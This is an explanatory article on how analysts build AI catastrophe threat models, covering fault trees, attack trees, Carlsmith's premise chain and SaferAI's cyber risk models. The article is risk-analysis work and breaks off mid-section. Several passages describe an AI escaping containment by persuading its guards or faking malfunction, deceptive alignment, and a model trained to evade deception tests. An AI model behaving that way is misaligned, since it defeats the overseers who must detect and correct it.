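# Reasoning backward from catastrophe in AI threat models, compared with forward scenarios

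## Threat models and the two directions of reasoning

A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a harm, and by which steps. Much of the research on the dangers of AI consists of threat models for events that have never happened. One such event is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. Because there are no past cases to count, an analyst has to reason out the path to the harm, either backward or forward. In backward reasoning, the analyst starts from a bad outcome and works out what must have been true for it to occur. In forward reasoning, the analyst starts from a present condition or a first event and works out what could follow.

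The starting point matters because AI companies use threat models to help decide what to test for. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do things that would help bring about severe harm. For example, before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released Claude, both companies gave the Alignment Research Center, an outside group, early access so it could check whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources on their own, as Koessler and Schuett recount in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Without a threat model, there is little basis for choosing which abilities to test or where to set the threshold.

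Some writers reserve the word "threat" for dangers that involve an adversary. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines threat modelling as the part of risk modelling that usually assumes an adversary who means to do harm, such as a cybercriminal or a terrorist organisation. It notes that other sources also count threats with no adversary. Research on AI catastrophes tends to use this wider sense. For example, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists loss of control alongside deliberate misuse among the field's threat models.

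### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of danger, and a harm is the damage that results when the danger takes effect. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, used the example of an ocean to separate hazard from risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth, because the ship is a safeguard. More safeguards make the risk smaller but never bring it to zero. They counted awareness as a safeguard too, since a driver who knows about the hole around the corner is safer than one who does not.

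A precursor state is a capability, behaviour or condition of the world that comes between the hazard and the harm on some path to catastrophe. Evaluators can look for precursor states while there is still time to act, which is the main practical reason for mapping the path.

Kaplan and Garrick went on to define risk as the answer to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, how bad are the consequences? Each answer to the first question is a scenario, and each scenario gets a likelihood and a measure of damage. The risk is the whole list:

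R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. Analysts often shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick thought misleading. A certain loss of $1,000 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 million have the same product, yet few people would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to keep the list, or to draw a curve from it that shows, for each level of damage, the probability of suffering at least that much.

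Critics of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), a large American estimate of the danger from nuclear power plants, had objected that a finite list of scenarios can't cover every possible accident, so the worrying ones may be those nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed and proposed adding an "other" category for everything left out, with its own probability. The analyst then has to ask what evidence bears on that probability, including the fact that no accident of the missing kind has yet occurred. They also observed that any alternative to building reactors would need a risk analysis with the same gap. Their method assigns a probability to the unknown scenarios without identifying any of them, and the direction of reasoning matters for identifying them.

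### Starting from the end and starting from the beginning

Suppose two analysts study a warehouse with a fire detector and a sprinkler valve. When the detector senses a fire, the valve should open and the water should put the fire out.

One analyst starts from "the warehouse burned down". For that to happen, a fire must have started and the sprinklers must have failed to stop it. The sprinklers fail if the detector misses the fire or the valve sticks. The analyst can then ask why a valve would stick or how a fire would start. The other analyst starts from "a fire starts" and follows events in order, asking whether the detector detects the fire and, if it does, whether the valve opens. If both work, the stock gets wet but the building survives. If either fails, the warehouse burns down.

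Both analysts find the detector and the valve. The backward analyst has no reason to describe the wet stock, because it is not on any path to the chosen ending, while the forward analyst takes the fire as given and so learns nothing about its causes. Neither thinks of a flood. An analyst who had started from "the stock was lost" might well have thought of one, which is one reason to choose the end state (the catastrophic outcome from which a backward analysis starts) carefully.

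Engineers call the backward direction deductive and the forward direction inductive. Here the terms describe only the direction of reasoning, not its certainty, since a backward analysis can miss a cause as easily as a forward one can miss a consequence. The standard diagram for backward analysis is the fault tree, whose root is the end state, called the top event. The forward counterpart is the event tree, which branches on whether each safeguard works or fails.

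Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, described both directions of reasoning in one picture. A system running as planned follows a line through all the conditions it could be in, and an accident is a departure from that line. The accident begins with an initiating event, branches according to what happens next, and stops at some end state. Branches from different initiating events may lead to the same end state. An analyst can list the initiating events and draw the tree leading out from each, or list the end states of interest and draw the tree leading into each. Kaplan also mentioned the option of picking a "middle state" and drawing trees in both directions from it. His middle states are similar to what AI researchers would call precursor states.

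Koessler and Schuett, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the distinction to companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at a wide variety of mental tasks. They reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from established industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For identifying risks, they recommended one technique that typically works forward and one that works backward.

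The forward technique is scenario analysis. A group picks a few driving forces, combines them in every consistent way, writes a scenario for each combination, and asks what risks each scenario would create or worsen. In an example Koessler and Schuett take from the energy industry, gas supplies may develop well or badly and the government may or may not intervene, which makes four scenarios. For an AI company, the driving forces might be technical breakthroughs, the open release of models, or relations between the United States and China. People who use the method have to consider several futures instead of one, and if events keep matching a dangerous scenario, the company has a warning. But the method includes no guidance on which driving forces to choose, and there is little evidence that scenarios developed this way come true.

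The backward technique is the fishbone method, named after the shape of its diagram. The risk goes at the head of the fish, and broad categories of cause, such as equipment, people and management, form the bones. The group then asks "why?" or "how might that occur?" within each category until the answers stop being useful. In Koessler and Schuett's aviation example, the head is a failed aircraft tyre. The group finds mismatched tyres under equipment, then traces the mismatch to an old tyre being replaced with a newer version. The categories make the group less likely to miss a cause than free discussion would, though it will miss the causes in any category it leaves out. The diagram also cannot show feedback loops, so Koessler and Schuett consider it a poor tool for risks such as competition between companies, where haste on each side increases haste on the other. They also warn that asking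 "why?" may bring up nothing new when people have already thought about a problem for years.

One of their examples appears under both headings. In a fishbone diagram, "AI system has situational awareness", roughly a system's ability to recognise its own circumstances, can be the head, and the group asks what would produce it. In scenario analysis, the group starts from an emergency in which an evaluation reveals high situational awareness, then reasons forward to consequences such as a greater chance that the model deceives people. A group can therefore use both methods on the same precursor state, reasoning backward to explain how it could arise and forward to explain why it would matter.

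### The Reactor Safety Study

The 1975 reactor study is the engineering precedent for using the two directions together. The US Atomic Energy Commission began it in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, and the newly created Nuclear Regulatory Commission published it. Like AI researchers, Rasmussen's team had to estimate a risk it could not measure, because no American commercial reactor had yet had an accident with a significant release of radioactivity.

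An earlier official study, from 1957, addressed only the third of the three questions. It estimated that a worst-case accident would cause 3,400 deaths and 7 billion dollars in damage, but could offer little more than expert opinion on how likely such an accident was. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes how this frightening estimate, which lacked a credible probability, became popular with opponents of nuclear power, and how much the Commission wanted to replace it.

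Rasmussen's team borrowed fault trees and event trees from other fields. According to Wellock, Bell Labs had devised fault trees in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, explains that event trees were a modified form of the decision trees that business analysts used.

An event tree began with a failure in the plant, such as a broken coolant pipe, and branched according to whether each safety system then worked: electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactivity, and the containment building. This produced thousands of possible accident paths. To estimate how likely each path was, the team needed the probability that each safety system would fail, but there were few records of whole systems failing. So it drew a fault tree for each system, working backward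 from the system's failure to problems with pumps and valves, operator errors and maintenance mistakes, for which data did exist. The event tree also determined the conditions each fault tree had to assume, because a cooling system may have to work after other equipment has broken down. In many cases, people and maintenance contributed more to a system's failure than the hardware did.

The team also reasoned backward, less conspicuously, at the very start of the study, when it chose which initial failures to examine. It asked what a large release of radioactivity would require. The fuel would have to melt, and fuel melts only when it produces more heat than the plant removes. In the reactor core, that can happen because cooling water is lost or because a disturbance upsets the balance between power and cooling. This physical reasoning let the team narrow an endless list of accidents to two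 families before anyone drew an event tree. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still conceded that no one could prove the list complete.

A review panel under the physicist Hal Lewis reported in 1978 that the study's methods were sound and its accident paths valuable, but that it understated its uncertainties and its executive summary promised too much. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a small loss of coolant, the kind of accident that the study had found to matter more than experts had supposed. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) quotes Robert Budnitz, a member of the Lewis panel who was sympathetic to the study but had also signed the panel's criticism. Some forty years after the study, he said that it had missed no important accident sequence and that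 its frequencies were "more or less right".

### Risk models and capability scores

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, want AI developers to adopt this kind of discipline. They define risk modelling as a combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, including the initiating event, the conditions it needs, the events in between, the barriers that may hold or fail, and the final damage. Risk estimation then assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps, in numbers where possible. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, scenario building answers the first question and risk estimation the other two. Touzet and colleagues insist on both because comparing dangers requires estimates, and estimates made without scenarios leave out whatever nobody measured.

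They find that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring what models can do. In their view, a capability is a source of risk, and a capability score belongs among the "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". If a model does well on a test of hacking skill, we can't tell from the score who would use the model, against which targets, or what defences they would meet, and the score doesn't measure harm or its likelihood. The score may not even measure hacking skill alone, since one benchmark often reflects several abilities at once.

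Analysts can still show the score to experts and ask how likely a particular step in a scenario becomes when a model of that ability is available. The answers will be rough, because there is little historical data and nobody can test a catastrophe under realistic conditions. Touzet and colleagues warn against trusting a figure just because it looks precise. By their argument, a developer who sets a capability threshold, adding safeguards at a given score, is responding to a hazard. That can be a sensible precaution when the rest of the risk model is missing, but the developer cannot tell from the score alone how large the risk is or whether the safeguards are enough.

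It is unclear how far the reactor methods apply to AI. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, take inspiration from the 1975 study but list reasons for caution. Classical methods assume that engineers can name most of the ways a system fails in advance. A general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings, its decision logic is opaque, and its errors can be hard to see in its output. It also has no evident equivalent of melting fuel, a condition that every serious reactor accident must involve. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI nonetheless asks developers of the most advanced models to carry out risk modelling with "state of the art" methods. The code does not define these methods, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts do not agree on what they are.

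## Fault trees: tracing a catastrophe to combinations of causes

After the reactor study, engineers wrote handbooks on how to build a fault tree. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the procedure for the American nuclear regulator, and *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) adapted it for NASA.

### Building the tree

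The whole tree depends on how the analyst words the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that a surprising number of analyses go wrong because the analyst never checked this wording with the decision-maker. They advise writing down what success would be and defining failure as falling short of it. For example, if a cooling system succeeds when at least two of its three pumps start and run for 12 hours, it fails when fewer than two do. For a crewed rocket, "loss of vehicle", "loss of crew" and "loss of mission" are different top events with different trees.

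The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. Vesely and colleagues use the example of a faulty telephone. If nobody can hear the bell from the far end of the house, the analyst only has to examine the telephone itself, but if there is static on the line, the analysis has to include the wires outside. They add that analysis is futile unless the system can be clearly identified, as a house's plumbing can and Dante's Inferno cannot.

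The analyst next identifies the immediate causes, following the NASA handbook's rule to "think small". If no water comes from a tap, the only immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. If no water is reaching it, the analyst moves one step up the pipe and looks for the immediate causes there. An analyst who jumped straight to the possibility that the water company had cut off the supply would miss every valve in between.

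A gate connects each event to its causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough. For example, a valve may be shut because it broke, because someone shut it by mistake, or because a test left it shut. An AND gate means all the causes must be present, as when a circuit loses power only if two fuel cells and a battery all fail.

The branches end at basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Analysts often stop at components for which failure data exist, such as pumps or valves. They may also leave a branch undeveloped because it matters little or because nobody has the information. The standard notation marks such a branch with a diamond, so readers can see the gap.

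The analyst uses the finished tree to find the minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the top event, but is no longer enough if any one of them is removed. If a set contains only one event, that event alone can cause the catastrophe.

### Numbers and shared causes

If the basic events are independent, meaning that one happening does not change the chance of another, two formulas carry their probabilities up the tree:

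AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The OR formula takes the chance that none of the events happens and subtracts it from one. Adding the probabilities would double-count cases in which two events happen together.

Take the warehouse with the fire detector and the sprinkler valve, and suppose that the chance of a fire in any year is 0.1. The detector fails to notice a fire with probability 0.05, and the valve sticks with probability 0.02. Either failure defeats the sprinklers, so an OR gate joins them, and the warehouse burns down only if there is a fire AND the sprinklers fail:

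P = 0.1 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.98) = 0.1 × 0.069 = 0.0069

That is about one chance in 145 each year. The minimal cut sets are "fire and failed detector" and "fire and stuck valve". A fire with both failures would also destroy the warehouse, but that set is not minimal, because a fire with either failure is enough. The set with the detector has a probability of 0.005 and the set with the valve 0.002, so an owner who can afford only one improvement should look at the detector first.

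That ranking can be useful even to people who distrust the total, but engineers have sometimes discarded both. Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that early in the Apollo programme, someone calculated the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. The result was so discouraging that NASA largely gave up quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

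Suppose the owner now installs a second detector, and either one can open the valve. If each fails with probability 0.05 and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But suppose the detectors also share a power supply that fails with probability 0.01. Both are then useless if the supply fails, or if the supply works and each detector fails by itself:

P = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0125

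This is five times the figure calculated by treating the events as independent, and most of it comes from a part that an analyst would have left out of the tree by stopping at "detector fails". The handbook therefore advises going a level deeper wherever two events might share power, signals or anything else.

When events are not independent, the AND formula needs a correction, which Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls essential to every calculation of this kind:

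p(A and B) = p(A) × p(B given A)

The second factor is the chance of B given that A has happened. Paté-Cornell warns that outside events such as floods and earthquakes can strike every part of a system at once, so backup parts may offer less protection than one would expect from their number.

### Barrett and Baum's tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2017), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied the method to AI in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. They based their fault tree on the literature of the time, above all Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The tree is now mainly of historical interest. Their example of AI's progress was IBM's Watson, which had won the quiz show Jeopardy!, and one of their main routes to superintelligence was a computer copy of a human brain.

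The fault tree's top event is a major global catastrophe, such as human extinction, caused by an AI far more intelligent than people in every respect. An AND gate connects this event to two branches, both of which must occur. In one, the AI gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to take over the world. In the other, its actions are unsafe.

Each branch needs three conditions. The AI gains its advantage only if superintelligence through self-improvement is possible, people build a "seed AI" that can improve itself, and containment fails. Its actions are unsafe only if human attempts to give it safe goals fail, the AI does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. If any of the six conditions is missing, this catastrophe does not happen.

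The lower layers name more specific precursor states. The seed AI might be a new design or a copy of a whole brain, and making a copy would require scanning the brain, converting the scan to digital form and running the result. The AI might then improve quickly, for instance because it had plenty of spare hardware, or slowly enough for people to intervene. It might escape containment by persuading its guards or pretending to malfunction. These escape behaviours are the part of the tree closest to what evaluators now look for in a model, whereas evaluators can't test a model to find out whether superintelligence is physically possible.

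Barrett and Baum also attached interventions to particular events:

- Review boards could stop risky projects or require containment.
- Enhanced human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff, though not a fast one.
- Confinement, or policing by other AIs, could make escape harder.
- Safety research could make unsafe goals less likely.

They linked each intervention separately to each event it might affect, because it might work better on some events than on others. A review board, for instance, might have more influence over a large dedicated project than over an AI that emerged from the internet.

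At two points they did not know which gate to use, so they labelled it "AND/OR?". One of these gates connects the failure of safety measures built into the seed AI with the failure of measures taken while it improves itself. If either kind of measure is enough to make the AI's goals safe, the goals are unsafe only when both fail, so the gate should be an AND. If the AI needs both kinds, one failure is enough to make its goals unsafe, so the gate should be an OR. If each kind fails independently with probability 0.2, the probability of unsafe goals is 0.04 with an AND gate and 0.36 with an OR gate.

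Elsewhere, Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on takeoff fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails, which is an OR gate. But they then explain that the AI must take off *and* escape, which requires an AND gate.

They assigned no probabilities, saying that rigorous figures would need far more research. Their companion chapter, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* (2017), describes how someone might add them. Large parts of the tree had no data, so the numbers would have to come from expert judgement, and experts' forecasts about AI had often been badly wrong. Barrett and Baum suggested asking AI experts which steps belong in the model, and asking experts in forecasting how long such steps usually take. They also wanted models to include intermediate predictions that someone could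 check before the final outcome.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The philosopher Carlsmith (2021) made a similar argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He broke one kind of catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability. The premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand the world well enough to see what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy.

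All the probabilities are for events by 2070, and each assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
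| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%.

The premises are in chronological order, so the argument can be read as a forward scenario, but Carlsmith chose them because the catastrophe requires them. In a fault tree, they would be six inputs to a single AND gate, and the only minimal cut set would contain all six.

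Other researchers who accepted the structure assigned very different probabilities. Open Philanthropy asked a group of reviewers for their own estimates. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turned Carlsmith's premises into an interactive model, calculated the risk implied by their answers. The median was 9.15%, and a curve fitted to the answers suggested that about one expert in ten would put the risk above 17%. A few reviewers gave no usable figure because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem.

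### Ways of surviving

Every fault tree has a mirror image, the success tree, which shows what would guarantee that the top event does not happen. Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from that side. They ask how humanity might survive AI for the next few thousand years and find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** the science proves too hard, and nobody can build extremely powerful AI.
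- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research.
- **Alignment:** powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable any AI that would.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which let a disaster through only where their holes line up. They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying together each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. They do this for several imaginary people, whose estimates of each layer's chance of success appear below.

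| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0001 |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 |
| Alignment fan | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.216 |
| Cultural plateau fan | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4788 |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6561 |

The paper also considers a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four layers a 5% to 25% chance of working. It reports a risk of roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

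These numbers are illustrative, and their wide range mostly shows how much small disagreements grow when multiplied. The authors conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose someone gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also believe that alignment or oversight would succeed more than 75% of the time if the plateaus failed, because 0.2 × 0.25 is 0.05. The authors find such confidence hard to justify, partly because oversight would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years while systems grew more powerful and small risks added up.

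Starting from survival also means that sceptics have to defend a story. "We will be fine" is a claim about the future, as are the accounts of catastrophe that sceptics may dismiss as speculation, and Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to say which layer they are counting on.

### The dispute over multiplying stages

An analyst can make almost any event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages and multiplying their probabilities. Six stages with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.53, and six at 0.8 give 0.26. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. It happens because people hesitate to call any one stage nearly certain, and they may forget that later stages often become more likely once the early ones have happened. The event may also be able to happen in ways that the chain of stages leaves out.

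Small adjustments change Carlsmith's result substantially. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of his first five premises raises his overall risk estimate from 5% to 12%. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the risk was at least 5%, but thought 5% was "much too low".

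Yudkowsky sees the many stages as a reason to suspect that the estimate is too low, but they make some sceptics trust the argument less. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a common reaction from sceptics, who can't find a specific flaw but consider such predictions "a bit abstract and a bit conjunctive" and think that arguments of this kind often turn out to be wrong.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid in itself. If a catastrophe requires all six conditions, it can't be more likely than the least likely of them. Each of Carlsmith's numbers also assumes the premises before it, as the multiplication requires. It is less clear whether anyone can really estimate probabilities this way. To judge the fifth premise, a person has to imagine a world where developers have deployed dangerous systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then estimate how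 well the people in that world would respond.

The objection about missing routes is stronger, but it applies to how people use the number. Carlsmith estimated the risk from one kind of AI failure, so his chain leaves out routes such as a terrorist group using AI as a weapon. A reader who takes his 5% as the total risk from AI is treating one branch of the fault tree as the whole tree. Jackson and colleagues similarly argue that if an AI risk model covers only some of the scenarios, its total is closer to a lower bound. Such a total can help compare interventions, but it is a poor basis for declaring a system safe.

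*AI Survival Stories* avoids part of this problem because each layer is broad. "Oversight fails" covers every way oversight could fail, including ways nobody has imagined. But missing a way of surviving would make Cappelen and colleagues' total too high, whereas Carlsmith's is too low if he missed a route to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add "other survival stories", though they doubt this would be enough to support the strong optimist's view.

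Another response is to avoid relying on one decomposition. The interactive model lets users combine the result of Carlsmith's chain with broader arguments, such as the worry that humans could lose their position as the most powerful species, and choose how much weight to give each. This protects against a badly constructed chain, but choosing the weights also requires judgement.

### How well the assumptions fit AI

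A fault tree works best when the top event is clear, the ways of failing are known, and the parts fail independently or from shared causes the analyst has found. All three conditions are hard to meet for AI.

The analyses above define their top events differently. Barrett and Baum assume that an AI with the power to take over the world is not in itself a catastrophe, so people could lose control of their future without the top event occurring. Carlsmith makes it a separate premise that permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, and gives that premise a 95% chance. Cappelen and colleagues count a world in which AI leaves people unable to make meaningful choices, but exclude one in which AI only holds political control. The percentages in these analyses are therefore not comparable as estimates of one event, and they also cover time spans that range from a few decades to a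 few thousand years.

The phrase "loss of control" is no clearer. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes a failure in a control system that contains an AI component from a general loss of control over the most advanced AI. Its case studies are all of the first kind. An analyst could draw a fairly ordinary fault tree for a failed control system, but general loss of control has no obvious boundary of the sort Vesely and colleagues require. The paper uses a method from systems safety, where researchers criticise fault trees for overlooking accidents in which no part breaks.

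Barrett and Baum were optimistic about identifying ways of failing. They argued that established methods should work because an AI catastrophe, like other technological disasters, would involve events, conditions and interactions between people and machines. Analysts can name some failures, such as deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to have the intended goals. Touzet and colleagues trace this failure to training that rewards outputs that trick human reviewers.

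Analysts who name a cause in a fault tree still need to estimate how often it occurs. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer, points out that industrial assessors usually have years of failure records and detailed causal models, while AI companies have benchmarks. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts have not even thought of many of the risks, so they can't assign them probabilities. Barrett and Baum added "other" boxes throughout their tree, much like the category that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, but an evaluator can't test for a cause that no one has specified.

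Independence may be the least realistic assumption of the three. Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent, and that this is "rarely justified". A model that is good at writing malicious software, for instance, is probably also good at avoiding detection. If an attack requires both abilities, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the danger, as it did for the detectors with one power supply. Correcting the error takes work because the number of possible connections grows quickly, from 10 pairs for five inputs to 45 pairs for ten.

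Safeguards can also fail from a shared cause. Cappelen and colleagues concede that conflict between humans and AI would make both alignment and oversight harder. Their formula allows for this because it uses the probability that oversight works once alignment has failed, but a reader who estimates the four numbers separately will leave out the effect of the shared cause.

The same problem can arise between a model and the tests meant to catch its deception. Reliability engineers distinguish evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones, which they discover only in an emergency, as with a flat spare tyre. The former ExxonMobil engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may also train it to evade them. A developer would then see fewer evident failures while the hidden ones remained. In a fault tree, "the model is deceptive" and "the test misses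 it" would look like separate events, but the same training could have caused both.

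## Attack trees and attack chains: starting from an attacker's goal

Most causes in a fault tree are breakdowns and mistakes. A valve's chance of sticking doesn't depend on how good the fire detector is, but a burglar looks for the weakest point and attacks there. Security engineers therefore use a different diagram, the attack tree, whose root is an adversary's goal and whose branches are ways of reaching it. The adversary chooses which branch to take. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularized the method with *Attack Trees* (1999), which uses the example of a safe.

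### Opening a safe

An attacker who wants to open Schneier's safe can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or arrange for someone to install the safe badly. Any one of these is enough, so an OR gate joins them. To learn the combination, the attacker can find it written down or get it from the owner, perhaps by bribery or by eavesdropping. Eavesdropping needs an AND gate, because the attacker has to both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it.

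The analyst puts a cost on each of the lowest entries and passes the costs upward:

AND gate: cost = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

OR gate: cost = the smallest of c₁, c₂, …, cₙ

Suppose it costs $20,000 to listen in on a safe's owner and $40,000 to get the owner to say the combination. Eavesdropping requires both, so it costs $60,000. If the owner would take a $20,000 bribe, that is the cheaper way to get the combination, so $20,000 passes up the tree. Picking the lock costs $30,000 and cutting the safe open costs $10,000, so the root takes the lowest figure, $10,000.

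Now suppose the owner buys a thicker safe that would cost $50,000 to cut. The cost of opening it rises only to $20,000, because the attacker switches to bribery. Accidental failures don't shift in this way, since a better fire detector doesn't make a valve stick more often. The owner has to look at the whole tree to find out how much protection an improvement adds.

The answer also depends on who is attacking. A thief without cutting equipment can't use the cheapest branch, and one who fears prison may not risk a bribe. An analyst can remove the branches a particular attacker couldn't or wouldn't use, then recalculate the cost at the root.

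### Attack chains and a shared list of stages

An attack chain is an ordered series of stages, all of which an attacker must complete. It follows one route through the attack tree, and in fault-tree terms its stages are all inputs to one AND gate. A defender can therefore stop that attack by blocking any one stage.

Analysts can't easily compare results if they each invent their own stages, so many use a published list. One is the Cyber Kill Chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Another is ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE compiles from real attacks. ATT&CK separates tactics, which are what an attacker is trying to achieve, from techniques, which are particular ways of achieving them. The tactics run from researching a target, through getting in and avoiding detection, to causing the final damage.

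Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that attackers may take the listed stages in a different order, repeat some and skip others. They still used ATT&CK because its 14 tactics could describe both an amateur's short attack and a state's long operation.

### SaferAI's nine cyber models

Murray and several of his co-authors work at SaferAI, and their report is one of the first attempts to quantify a whole set of AI-assisted attacks. They considered drawing full attack trees but settled for chains of broad stages. A detailed tree describes one particular computer network, and AI might help attackers differently on another. There is also little data about individual networks, and experts would have had to estimate an impractical number of probabilities.

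The team first chose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, target and attack. There were about 560 possible combinations, according to the companion paper by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, the team dropped combinations that were unrealistic, too similar to others or unlikely to change much with AI, and favoured attacks that were already common. Nine remained, ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a state spying on another government. Two pairs differ mainly in the size of the target, so that the team could look for signs that AI lets attackers take on larger victims.

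For each scenario, the model multiplies four quantities:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

To break down the chance of success, the team reasoned backward from the harmful event to the steps it required, a process they call "akin to" fault tree analysis. They kept a stage only if failing at it would defeat the attack. Since the attacker must pass every stage, the chance of success is the product of the probabilities of passing each one, given success at the stage before, as in Carlsmith's chain of premises.

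When a stage can be completed in several ways, the models use the usual AND and OR gates, plus a CHOICE gate for an attacker who can try only one of the options. If two methods each work half the time, independently of each other, an attacker who can try both succeeds 75% of the time, compared with 50% for an attacker who can try only one.

The team then estimated a baseline, the risk if attackers get no useful help from AI. They based it on past incidents, police and industry reports, and case studies, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. An expert reviewed each model. To test whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one review, and the expert objected to all three.

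The team then needed to estimate an AI model's effect on an attack from its test results. From more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks, they selected Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and asked experts how likely a particular attacker would be to get through a particular stage with help from a model that could solve a given task but none harder.

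The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine gave estimates for one scenario, in which a criminal group holds a small company's data to ransom. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, covering ten quantities at five levels of difficulty, and give a best guess, a plausible range and a degree of confidence for each. They then discussed their answers and estimated again. Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same figure for every level of difficulty.

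Because this took so much of the experts' time, the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five invented specialists for the other eight scenarios. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

Finally, a computer combined the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, it picked one expert, drew a value for every quantity from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. The result is a spread of possible figures for annual damage in dollars, which shows how unsure the experts were.

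### What the models found

The team compared the baseline with two levels of AI. The first matched the best performance on the two benchmarks as of October 2025, which newer systems have since exceeded. The second was a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

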